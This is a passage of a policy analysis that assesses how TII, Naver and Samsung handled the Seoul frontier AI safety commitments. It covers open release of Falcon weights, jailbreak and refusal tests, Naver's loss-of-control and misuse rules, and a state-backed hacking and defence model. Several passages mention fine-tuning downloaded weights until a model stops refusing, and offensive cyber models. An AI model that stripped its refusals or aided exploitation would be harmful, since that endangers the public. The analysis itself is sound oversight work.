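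TII is legally a company with its own chief executive, but the council above it has unusually wide powers. The council pools research funds and drives policy and regulation, according to its profile on the website of the Abu Dhabi Space Debate conference.

This makes the Seoul text's provisions on home governments almost circular. If TII drafted a threshold for biological weapons and wanted its government's view, an obvious person to ask would be Faisal Al Bannai, who advises the country's president on strategic research and advanced technology. But Al Bannai is also secretary-general of the council that owns TII, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), so he would be commenting on his own organisation's threshold. The federal AI ministry would be somewhat more independent, since TII belongs to the emirate, not the federation,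 but that separation is limited because the president of the Emirates is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi. There is no known public record of a safety review by either government.

### The promise to release models openly

*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government's press release for the Seoul commitments, included statements from many signatories. In hers, Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, wrote that trustworthiness and safety must stay at the core of the technology's development, and that TII was "committed to open source its large language models". *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) reported both points the same day.

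Aaraj did not mention a safety framework, whereas G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, promised "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance" in the same press release. Such statements are a poor guide to whether a developer will publish a framework, even if this difference looks significant in hindsight. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing his company's framework in Paris, but Inflection did not publish one either.

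Aaraj's commitment to open release rules out most of the safeguards a developer could add later. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these controls and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Nobody can recall copied weights, so once an open model is released, its developer can no longer keep the Seoul promise not to deploy it.

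TII's licences make withdrawal even harder. In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, TII (2024) issued a licence for its Falcon 2 model that grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to use, modify and share it. Users must follow the latest version of an acceptable use policy, so TII can add prohibitions after release, but it has no way to see who is breaking them. The September 2023 licence for Falcon 180B also required anyone offering that model as a hosted service to get separate permission, but the Falcon 2 licence dropped this condition.

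TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3, dated seven months after the summit, prohibits four kinds of use: breaking the law, harming minors or other living beings, spreading falsehoods to harm people, and harassment or defamation. It does not name weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The first two prohibitions would cover an attempt to build a biological weapon, but a licence is unlikely to stop anyone willing to try. The policy also binds only users, while the Seoul text calls for rules that bind the developer.

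A developer can release model weights openly and still have a framework. Meta published one while releasing open models, and G42's allows open release of models below a threshold. In a framework of its own, TII would have to set a similar limit, which would make Aaraj's commitment conditional. TII could also apply stronger safeguards on its own Falcon Chat platform, where it plans to offer its newest language model, Falcon-Emirati.

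### What TII has published about safety

Neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues found a framework from TII, and none was known as of 6 December 2026, 22 months after the deadline. TII's published safety material comes with individual models.

| Date | Release | Largest model (parameters) | Related safety material |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion | Acceptable use policy; permission required for hosting |
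| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11 billion | Acceptable use policy |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 10 billion | Acceptable use policy with four prohibitions |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R | 7 billion | Tests of refusals and resistance to jailbreaks |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1-Arabic | 34 billion | A paragraph on bias and false information |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion | None in the announcement |

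The most substantial item is an appendix to the technical report on Falcon-H1R, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave the model 81,970 prompts from public safety benchmarks. Many were harmful requests, and some were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, rated 98.19% of the final answers as safe, but only 92.60% of the reasoning that the model wrote before answering.

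These averages are a poor measure of safety on the hardest prompts. More than half of the prompts came from a single benchmark, and only 50 came from a set of ready-made jailbreaks. For those 50, the classifier rated five answers and ten reasoning texts as unsafe.

Chaabane and colleagues argue that the gap between reasoning and answers is not a safety failure, because the model has to reason about a harmful request to determine why it should refuse. They suggest organisations may prefer to show users only the final answers. That could work for a hosted service, but anyone who downloads Falcon-H1R can read all its reasoning, including any harmful detail.

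The appendix, like the published tests of G42's K2 Think, measures refusals rather than dangerous capabilities. Falcon-H1R is probably too small to have such capabilities, but TII could have checked this with the public biology and hacking benchmarks that G42's framework names. TII used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for one stage of the model's training, and running a few benchmarks takes far less computing power.

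TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) leaves most of the safety work to users. It warns them about bias and invented facts, and recommends that they test the model and add "appropriate guardrails" before using it in sensitive applications. This advice is reasonable for a hospital or law firm that wants to avoid mistakes, but it does not address deliberate misuse.

### Falcon's distance from the frontier

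TII might have published no framework because its models fall outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI, and there is good evidence that they do. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) included comparisons with PaLM, then one of Google's largest models. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2025) compared TII's new 34-billion-parameter model mainly with open models of up to about 70 billion parameters. The TII model scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on difficult mathematics (40.7% to 38.1%) and lower on a broad test of knowledge (83.5% to 86.0%). The comparison did not include the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

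The amount of computing power used in training gives a rough check. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. The largest Falcon-H1 model has 33.6 billion parameters and trained on about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (33.6 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times as many. Some of TII's latest releases are not general-purpose models. The definition in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* requires a model to perform a wide variety of tasks, and two of the three models TII announced in October 2026 only transcribe speech or extract text from Arabic documents.

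Falcon's distance from the frontier is well documented and may explain why TII has no framework, but TII does not appear to have given a public reason. The explanation is also weak, because Falcon was already behind when TII signed, and G42, Naver and Cohere published frameworks although their models trailed too. METR also offers an example, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", and is willing to help developers write their own.

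### Law, customers and suppliers

No law in the Emirates seems to require a framework. Stelling and colleagues identified two jurisdictions whose rules refer to such frameworks, the European Union and California. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The lack of a domestic requirement removes one source of pressure on TII, but G42 is subject to the same national law and has published a framework.

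Although it is a government laboratory, TII has outside customers and suppliers that could ask for a framework, so a complete lack of them cannot explain why it has not published one. Amazon offers six Falcon-H1 models to its cloud customers, as Zuo announced in *TII Falcon-H1 models now available on Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*, a post written jointly with Amazon. Nvidia offers a Falcon 3 model for research and development in *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct*, with a notice that Nvidia neither owns nor developed it. TII also needs Nvidia's chips, and any that it runs in the Emirates would have required an American export licence.

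TII has other outside partners. It advertised a worldwide call for developers to build products on Falcon. AI71, a company that TII's parent council helped launch, ran the call. At Davos in January 2026, TII announced a centre for frontier technologies with the World Economic Forum, according to Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’*.

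A narrower version of the explanation is more plausible. TII has outside partners, but none is known to have made a framework a condition of working with it. Amazon and Nvidia have both published frameworks, so they would know what to ask for, but they may see little reason to ask when the models are of this size and anyone can download them. Because TII is publicly funded, it also has no private investor to satisfy, as G42 does with Microsoft. The distribution deals and the public funding are documented, but their effect on TII's decision is an inference.

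### One government, two outcomes

Only G42 published a framework, and the factors it shares with TII cannot by themselves explain why. These include the lack of a domestic law, Abu Dhabi's ambition to build its own AI, the Seoul deadline, and a government that could have reminded both developers of that deadline.

If state control helped developers keep their Seoul commitments, TII should have done better than G42, which the government only partly owns. Abu Dhabi probably did not make a safety framework a priority for either developer. Officials may also have thought one good framework was enough for the emirate's reputation. If TII had shared a framework only with the government, that would not meet the commitments, which let developers withhold sensitive details but not the whole document.

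Two developers are a very small sample, and these two differ in more than their ownership. G42 sells cloud services, is building very large data centres with American partners, and had help with its framework from METR and SaferAI. TII is a research laboratory whose leaders stress national capability. According to Al Bayan, Al Bannai said at the launch of Falcon-Emirati that having this technology in the Emirates gave the country real freedom to set its own priorities. A developer with that aim has less need to reassure foreigners, although this too is an inference.

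G42 and TII differ less in practice than in their documents. Neither has published a test of a model against a threshold for severe risk. G42 has at least stated when it would stop releasing weights openly, while TII has made no such statement about Falcon and releases models under licences it cannot revoke.

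## Naver's frameworks of 2024 and 2026

Naver published its first AI safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing the Seoul commitments and nearly eight months before their deadline. The framework covered loss of control and misuse, and included a rule against deploying the riskiest systems. In July 2026 Naver issued version 2.0, which covers consumer services in more detail but has no loss-of-control category and no rule that forbids deployment. Naver explained why it widened the framework but not why it left these out, and it has not made clear whether the 2024 rules still apply.

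### Ties to the South Korean state

The National Pension Service, Naver's largest shareholder, owns about 9% of the company, but there is no sign that the fund has used its votes to influence AI safety. Naver's personal ties to the government are closer. In June 2025 President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI innovation at Naver's cloud subsidiary, as his senior secretary for AI. Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, became minister for small businesses the following month.

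Public money reaches Naver mostly through its subsidiary Naver Cloud. In 2025 the government chose Naver Cloud as one of three companies to buy and run AI chips for Korean researchers and firms, under a programme worth nearly 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion). That August, the science ministry also picked it as one of five teams to build a sovereign model, developed in South Korea without dependence on foreign technology. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud in January 2026 because its model used a vision component with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry scored the teams on benchmarks, expert reviews and user ratings, and is not known to have required tests for severe risks.

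In September 2026 Naver Cloud, competing against SK Telecom, won a second ministry project, to build a model specialised in cybersecurity. According to *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (장, 2026), an interview with two Naver Cloud executives, the government provides 256 Nvidia B200 chips, mainly for processing data and for the later stages of training. Naver Cloud adds 4,000 chips of its own, worth about 200 billion won. The 32 organisations that joined Naver Cloud in the project include LG AI Research and the state-owned operator of South Korea's nuclear power plants.

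Under the plan for the cybersecurity model, universities and the Financial Security Institute will evaluate the model's performance and safety, but they also belong to the group building it. Naver Cloud intends to seek further checks from outside bodies such as the National Security Research Institute.

Naver Cloud has also presented a small model for drones and tactical vehicles, according to the OECD's *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

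The government has followed up on safety promises at least once. In November 2024 Naver and five other Korean companies told a conference how they were carrying out a pledge from that May, covering their risk management plans, research and internal governance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*. The pledge was separate from the Seoul commitments. South Korea's AI safety institute opened the same month and kept its model evaluations private. It decided only in June 2026 to publish results gradually, according to 이 (2026), *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. The institute may have tested Naver's models in its first year and a half without the public knowing.

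### Loss of control: a schedule for testing

The 2024 framework exists in three forms. Naver announced it in a press release on 17 June and posted the text (NAVER, 2024) on its AI website on 7 August. A later PDF (NAVER, 2024) is still dated June, but the cover bears the name of the AI Safety Center, which the company founded only in March 2026, so Naver must have reissued the document after that. The rules in the PDF match those in the August post, and the main difference is an added chapter on future plans.

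Naver defined loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", which it said went far beyond the effects of current automation. To watch for this risk, Naver sorted AI systems into three levels.

| Level | Naver's description | How often to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Very large AI systems | No set cycle |
| Frontier AI | The most capable systems that exist now or will in the next few years | Every three months, or earlier if performance rises sixfold |
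| Future AI | Systems that do not exist yet | To be decided once their capabilities are clearer |

Performance is hard to express as a multiple. A model that scores 20% on a test can improve at most fivefold, because the maximum is 100%. Naver therefore suggested computing power as an indicator, reasoning that larger systems usually perform better.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Naver evaluates a frontier model on 1 March. The model took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the next evaluation is due by 1 June. Naver then trains a larger successor.

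1. On 5 April the successor's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, five times the earlier total. Naver does not yet have to evaluate it.
2. On 20 April the training reaches 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is six times the earlier total. Naver evaluates the model at once, six weeks ahead of schedule.
3. If that evaluation becomes the new baseline, the next early one comes at 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise Naver evaluates the model again by 20 July.
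4. In May, Naver trains the model further to use tools and work without supervision. This adds only 5% to the total, so it does not trigger an early evaluation, even if the model has become much better at acting on its own.

The last step shows the main weakness of computing power as an indicator. Developers now get large improvements from a final stage of training that uses relatively little computing power, and the quarterly evaluation might not detect them for up to three months. Step 3 depends on a guess because Naver did not define the baseline for the sixfold rise.

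A more serious gap is that the schedule determines when Naver tests, but not what it tests for or how it responds to the results. The sixfold rise is not a threshold in the sense of the Seoul commitments, because reaching it does not oblige Naver to add safeguards or stop. METR likewise found that the framework has no capability thresholds.

The schedule may never have applied to any Naver model. The framework sets a cycle only for frontier AI, and in the reissued PDF Naver calls its flagship, HyperCLOVA X, a "hyperscale" language model. Naver also says in the framework that large language models in general should undergo periodic reviews, so it may have intended to include HyperCLOVA X. If it did, about eight quarterly evaluations should have taken place before version 2.0 appeared. Naver is not known to have published any results from them, although it had not promised to.

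### Misuse: a rule against deployment

Naver's main example of misuse was the development of biological or chemical weapons. The framework sorts each system by its purpose and by how much it needs safeguards, which gives four outcomes.

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until additional safeguards are in place |
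| Special purpose | Give access only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

A model for developing biochemical materials would count as special-purpose. In an example from its press release, Naver would offer such a model only to suitably qualified users if it needed few safeguards. Naver would not deploy one that needed many. A general chatbot that could also help with weapons would go in the top right cell, and Naver would have to restrict that ability before release.

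The cell that forbids deployment is the closest Naver came to the Seoul promise to stop, but it is weaker. It covers only deployment, so Naver could keep developing the system and using it internally, and Naver did not explain how to tell a low need for safeguards from a high one. It is also unclear how strict the rule is. According to the press release, Naver would withhold any system with a high need for safeguards, whatever its purpose, until it had reduced the risks. The framework makes no exception for special-purpose systems, but says only that such cases may arise "in theory".

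The practical work Naver described in 2024 mostly concerned other harms. Its researchers had built Korean datasets to detect social bias and harmful answers, and applied them to HyperCLOVA X. In April 2024 Naver held a red-teaming contest that covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination. This work is valuable because most safety benchmarks are not in Korean, but it does not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

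### Why SaferAI gave Naver 10%

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave the 2024 framework 10% overall, ahead of only Cohere's. It scored 7% on risk identification, 7% on risk analysis, 8% on risk treatment and 18% on governance. The individual scores varied widely.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often to evaluate models | 90% | A fixed interval and a performance trigger |
| Rules for deciding on deployment | 50% | A clear matrix, but little on how to apply it |
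| Coverage of known risks | 25% | No nuclear or radiological risks, manipulation or automated AI research |
| Thresholds described in words | 10% | No detail on what Naver would measure |
| Rule to halt work when safeguards fall short | 10% | Delays deployment but never halts development |
| Measures to protect model weights | 0% | None described |
| Sharing of test results | 0% | No promise to inform the public or the authorities |
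| Repetition of tests by outsiders | 0% | Not mentioned |

The total is low mostly because the framework is short. Naver got no credit on dozens of criteria that the framework didn't address, including how Naver would try to bring out a model's full abilities during a test. Unlike G42, Naver had also not worked with SaferAI on the text. But the gaps in thresholds and protection of model weights directly concern the Seoul commitments, and a more generous grader would have found them too.

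Stelling and colleagues graded only the 2024 text, so Naver's 10% score does not apply to version 2.0. Under the study's published weights, about 1.1 of those 10 percentage points came from the evaluation schedule and another 0.8 from the rules on deployment. Version 2.0 leaves out or changes these two features, which together made up nearly a fifth of the score.

### Version 2.0

Naver published version 2.0 of its framework on 7 July 2026 and presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day (NAVER, 2026). This version covers services, such as a shopping assistant or AI-written search summaries, rather than single models. Naver now looks for risks by combining three groups it wants to protect with three values.

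- The groups are users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem".
- The values are life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination.

This gives nine combinations, and Naver considers each of them for a given service. For example, a shopping assistant that steers people towards a fraudulent seller would harm users' economic value. A search service that gives dangerous medical advice would threaten users' physical safety.

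Naver then uses a new matrix to decide how much care a service needs. Services that use high-impact AI, as South Korean law defines it, are in a "special domain". All others are in the general domain, where Naver also considers how widely people will use the service.

| Type of service | Risk level | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High | Assesses the impact before launch and keeps evaluating safety afterwards |
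| Special domain, low impact | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, broad use or high expected impact | Notable | Sets up suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use and low impact | Low | Sets up safety measures, then responds to problems after launch |

None of these outcomes is a refusal to launch. Naver plans to decide after each safety evaluation whether a service meets its standards, so a service could presumably fail. But Naver did not set out those standards or say what would happen if a service failed.

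Version 2.0 is stronger on organisation. In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer. Service teams carry out the framework with guidance from the centre, and the board's risk management committee makes the final decisions. A company-wide consultation process, CHEC 2.0, follows each service from planning until after launch. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver had already applied the process to AI Tab, one of its new services.

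In September 2026 Naver also published an AI Safety Progress Report, with examples of how it had applied version 2.0 to real services (정, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*, 2026). The headline of 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) gives the scale as 110 risks and 10,000 checks. This is more evidence of practice than Naver offered in 2024, but it does not show that any of the checks concerned weapons or loss of control. The services named as examples are search, shopping and weather.

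### What changed between the versions

| Subject | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI systems, chiefly language models | Services that may combine several models |
| Loss of control | One of two risk categories | No category |
| Misuse | The other category, with biological and chemical weapons as the example | Builds on the 2024 misuse risks, but names no weapons |
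| Economic harm and discrimination | Not risk categories | Two of the three protected values |
| Timing of evaluations | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Computing power as an indicator | Yes | No |
| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Assess before launch, evaluate afterwards |
| Access for authorised users only | Required for some special-purpose systems | Not mentioned |
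| Information for users | Guides to using AI | Notices about generative AI and channels for complaints |
| Unit in charge | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board, through its risk management committee |
| Public reporting | No regular report promised | Regular reports on safety work |

The new category of physical safety could include some severe risks. A biological attack would threaten the lives of members of society, so a Naver employee who applied the nine combinations carefully might consider it. But the 2024 framework named the danger and pointed to a response, whereas version 2.0 relies on the service's reviewer to identify the danger and decide how to respond.

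Naver gives three reasons for the new approach. First, it is adding AI to services across the company, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. Second, its services now often combine several models, some from other developers, so a review of one model may miss problems that arise from the combination. Third, law and policy have changed, and Naver cites South Korea's AI Basic Act.

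All three are good reasons to review services. An error that does little harm in a weather summary could be expensive in an assistant that spends a user's money. Such harms are also much more likely in the near future than a catastrophe caused by one of Naver's models, and the new framework may well prevent more of them than the old one did.

None of the reasons explains why Naver left out loss of control or the rule against deployment. A model that can help make a biological weapon has that ability in every service that gives users open access to it. Combining models adds a source of risk without removing any. Relying on other developers to test the models Naver buys from them for severe risks could justify a lighter approach, but Naver did not make this argument. It ends the document by noting that AI agents increasingly reason and act by themselves, and promises to examine risks that "need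 to be newly defined". The growing autonomy of agents is a reason to keep the loss-of-control category, which Naver had already defined in 2024.

Naver may have dropped the human disempowerment category because its models are well behind the leading ones and staff found little use for the tests, though it has not given this reason. That would justify testing less often, but not dropping the category.

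### Whether the 2024 rules still apply

Version 2.0 refers to the 2024 framework as "NAVER ASF Beta", which makes the first framework look like a trial. The word "beta" does not appear in the press release, the August post or the reissued PDF. Naver has not announced that it withdrew the earlier rules, and the evidence on whether they are still in force is mixed.

Several facts suggest that the 2024 rules still apply. Naver reissued the 2024 document under the name of its new safety centre, which it probably would not have done if the centre considered the document obsolete. Version 2.0 builds on the misuse risks in the earlier version. 정 says version 2.0 covers the performance and risk level of models as well as the protection of users and services, which could mean that the model rules remain in force alongside the new ones.

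The case that the 2024 rules have lapsed is somewhat stronger, and they are probably dormant even if nobody formally repealed them. Lee calls version 2.0 an update of the framework and reports that Naver replaced a single standard centred on performance with one that includes context, use and impact. The new division of responsibilities does not include the Future AI Center, which the 2024 rules put in charge of discussing risks. Naver also describes its evaluation process in some detail in version 2.0 without mentioning a quarterly review.

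Naver could settle the matter with one sentence, but so far it has only partly met its duty under the Seoul commitments to explain changes. It has given reasons for what it added but not for what it left out.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, less than six months before version 2.0 of Naver's framework. The Act imposes three main kinds of duties, and the new framework has counterparts to two of them.

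| Duty | Who must comply | Counterpart in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that a service uses AI, and label generated content, including content that looks real | Providers of generative AI; those of high-impact AI must give the notice too | Information on generative AI, with notices on output that people could mistake for real content |
| Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Providers of high-impact AI | The special domain |
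| Identify, assess and reduce risks across a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the science ministry | Developers of systems above a threshold of computing power | None |

High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in areas listed in the law, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans and transport. Providers should also try to assess the effects on people's basic rights, a step that resembles Naver's assessment before launch. The law exempts systems used only for national defence or security, so a model that only the armed forces use could fall outside all these duties.

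The third duty is closest to the Seoul commitments, but its threshold is very high. A government decree sets it at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

No Korean model is known to have reached the threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean models of early 2026, has 519 billion parameters but uses only about 33 billion for each token, and trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token gives:

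6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is one fiftieth of the threshold. Naver's cybersecurity model could come much closer. If each of its 4,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for the five months until the government's interim evaluation in February 2027, the total will be about 5 × 10²⁵, or half the threshold. The actual total will probably be lower, since the chips will not all be training the model for the whole period.

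The legal duties that matter to Naver now therefore concern services and users, while the duties on severe risk apply to models larger than any it is known to have trained. A company that designed its framework around the law would produce something like version 2.0. Naver lists the Act among its reasons and uses the Act's definition of high-impact AI to decide which services belong in the special domain, which is direct evidence of the law's influence. Naver's strategy of adding AI to every service also gave it a business reason for the change, so the law may only have reinforced what Naver wanted to do anyway.

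The law did not require Naver to drop anything. Fines are also low, capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. The law is more likely to divert attention from voluntary commitments. A safety team that must produce notices, explanations and impact assessments will spend its time on those, and can easily neglect a voluntary promise about human disempowerment. Naver's old sixfold rule had one advantage over the legal threshold, because a relative measure can prompt a test at any size of model.

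Outside evaluation could make up for some of what Naver left out. 유 (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*, contrasts self-checks with the outside evaluations that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have introduced, and says Naver is extending its own management system across its services. Naver promises in version 2.0 to consult independent experts in its safety evaluations and key decisions, and lists the AI safety institute among its partners. It has not promised that outsiders will test its models for severe risks.

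### The cybersecurity model as a test case

The state-supported cybersecurity project is the first Naver project where these omissions could matter a great deal. LG AI Research's model will search for weaknesses and work out how to exploit them, Naver Cloud's will try to detect and block the attacks, and both will improve through repetition. After the project ends, the partners intend to develop the models until they can do both jobs. The training data will include records of how malware behaves and of how security experts solved real attack and defence problems.

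The partners' goals are below the frontier. 장 reports that LG's model should reach at least 80% of the performance of GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, on a hacking benchmark. Naver plans a model of about 300 billion parameters by February, while *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* (Han, 2026) refers in its headline to two models of around 700 billion. A specialised model can be stronger in its own field than its size suggests, and the Naver executives are counting on that.

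Under the 2024 framework, such a model would count as special-purpose. Naver would have to restrict it to authorised users or, if it needed strong safeguards, not deploy it. Under version 2.0, the same model might belong to the special domain when it protects a power station or a nuclear plant, because the law lists those areas. Otherwise it would be in the general domain, where having few users would count towards a lower risk level, even though a few people with a powerful hacking tool can do more damage than millions with a shopping assistant. If Naver judged the potential impact to be high, it would have to set up safety measures in advance, but version 2.0 does not require it to limit access, protect the model weights or withhold the model.

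## Samsung's framework for AI on devices

Samsung Electronics announced its AI Safety Framework in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. The five-page document covers everyday faults of AI in consumer products, such as toxic, biased or false output. It does not address severe risks, and it has no thresholds or rule for stopping. Samsung presents it as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broader promise that fourteen companies made the day after the Seoul commitments.

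### A private company with public support for its chips

Samsung is a private national champion. Its largest shareholder is Samsung Life Insurance, which together with related parties held 21.16% of the voting shares at the end of 2025, according to Samsung's *2025 Business Report*. Foreign investors held 47% of the common stock in March 2026. The National Pension Service owns more than 5%, though one can infer little about AI policy from that stake.

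The state gives Samsung much more support than that stake suggests, but mainly for its chip business. Two days after Samsung signed the Seoul commitments, President Yoon Suk Yeol announced 26 trillion won of support for the semiconductor industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Announcement of 26 Trillion Won Semiconductor Support Plan*. In the week of the Paris summit, The Asia Business Daily reported that a parliamentary subcommittee had backed raising the tax credit for large companies' investment in chip factories from 15% to 20%.

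In February 2026, a state fund and five commercial banks agreed to lend Samsung 2.5 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) at low interest for a plant in Pyeongtaek that will make AI chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Pyeongtaek Plant 5 Selected* reports that the loans should allow the plant to open in 2028 instead of around 2030. *The Special Act on Semiconductors Took Effect Today* (Song, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the national and local governments have also been allowed to pay 50–100% of the cost of power, water and roads for chip clusters.

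Samsung has a smaller role in the government's plans for AI models. It led none of the five teams that The Korea Times (2025) listed as presenting sovereign models in December 2025. There is clearer evidence of political sponsorship. OpenAI (2025) announced a partnership with Samsung in October 2025, after the two companies' leaders met President Lee Jae-myung at his office.

No public evidence suggests that any of this support came with a condition on AI safety. South Korea co-hosted the summit where Samsung signed and has since had several chances to ask the company about its thresholds. Officials may have asked in private, but the published framework did not change as a result.

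### What the five pages contain

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* describes two processes. The first, data and model governance, is mostly record-keeping. Staff specify the data they need, monitor how they acquire it, verify it and register it. They document each dataset on a data card and each model on a model card, and use a checklist to assess fairness, transparency and accountability.

The second process is safety evaluation and red-teaming, which has four phases.

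1. Planning. Evaluators and developers work out how the model could fail or come under attack, and set the goals and scope of the tests.
2. Analysis and design. They assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and other models for comparison, and design hostile tests.
3. Evaluation and testing. They compare the model with the others and attack it by hand and with automated tools, in an environment separate from working products. Developers receive interim reports.
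4. Operation and maintenance. Developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or switching to a safer one, and evaluators plan a new assessment to check that it worked.

The evaluations use public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. Samsung does not identify the benchmarks or give a pass mark. Comparing a model with others helps show whether it is unusually toxic or unreliable, but it is a poor way to detect severe risks, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would look normal if all the others could too.

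The red-teaming builds on Samsung's existing process for developing secure products, so it concentrates on weaknesses that attackers could exploit. This suits a phone assistant that someone might trick into revealing private messages. Finding out whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work, however, requires biologists and tests designed to bring out the model's full abilities.

The AI Strategy Team, an operational team, runs these processes with other departments. Samsung's *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a web page last updated on 26 June 2026, adds that an AI Governance Council oversees development and reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. A serious warning could therefore reach the top of the company, but Samsung has not said which test results would require one.

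### The framework against the Seoul text

| Seoul commitments | Samsung's framework | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: publish a framework focused on severe risks | Published, but about everyday faults | No |
| I: assess risks across a model's life, considering outside evaluations | Regular assessment of models; no outside evaluators | Partly |
| II: set thresholds for severe risks | None | No |
| III: explain how to find and apply mitigations, including security for model weights | Retraining or a safer model; protection for data, but none described for weights | Partly |
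| IV: say what happens at a threshold, and stop if necessary | None | No |
| V: keep improving methods and follow new standards and science | Repeated assessments; processes updated as laws change | Partly |
| VI: assign roles and resources | AI Strategy Team in charge; resources planned for each evaluation | Mostly |
| VII: report publicly on all of this | The document itself, with no promise to publish test results | Barely |
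| VIII: explain what part outsiders play | Not mentioned | No |

Samsung does best on organisation and worst on the paragraphs that could require it to stop a release. Its closest equivalent to a stopping rule is the option of switching to a safer model, since developers would presumably not release the model they replaced. But this is one of several remedies, and developers can choose whichever they consider most appropriate.

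Samsung's framework does not cover help with chemical or biological weapons or AI that evades human oversight, the two severe risks that the ministers in Seoul gave as examples. The company's ethics page comes slightly closer, because it lists "dangerous information" and misuse of a model's output among the risks its safety checks address. Dangerous information could include instructions for a weapon or bad medical advice, and Samsung does not explain which it means.

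The ethics page also describes one outside check, a 2023 certification by the Korea Standards Association that Samsung's home appliance business manages AI according to an international standard. The association assessed how the business manages security, fairness, transparency, and the quality of data and systems, so the certificate does not address the gaps on severe risks.

METR lists Samsung's document separately from the twelve published frameworks for severe risks, and the comparison with the Seoul text supports that decision. Unlike TII and Mistral AI, Samsung published a real safety document, but it is not the kind the Seoul commitments asked for.

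### Two promises made a day apart

Samsung's ethics page instead says the company joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled it in February 2025, partly by announcing the framework. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, although the UK government listed Samsung Electronics among their sixteen signatories on 21 May 2024.

Companies announced the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) on 22 May at a forum held alongside the summit. The pledge has three parts.

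- Responsible development. Companies will have internal policies for finding and assessing risks, use the results of evaluations and respond to safety incidents. They will also work on ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
- Sustainable development and innovation. They will keep investing in advanced models, support smaller firms and train skilled workers.
- Equitable benefits. They will support wider access to computing power and data, and offer services that help vulnerable groups.

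Eight of the signatories had also made the Seoul commitments.

| What they signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both promises | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics |
| The Business Pledge only | Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce, SK Telecom; Cisco joined in August 2024 |

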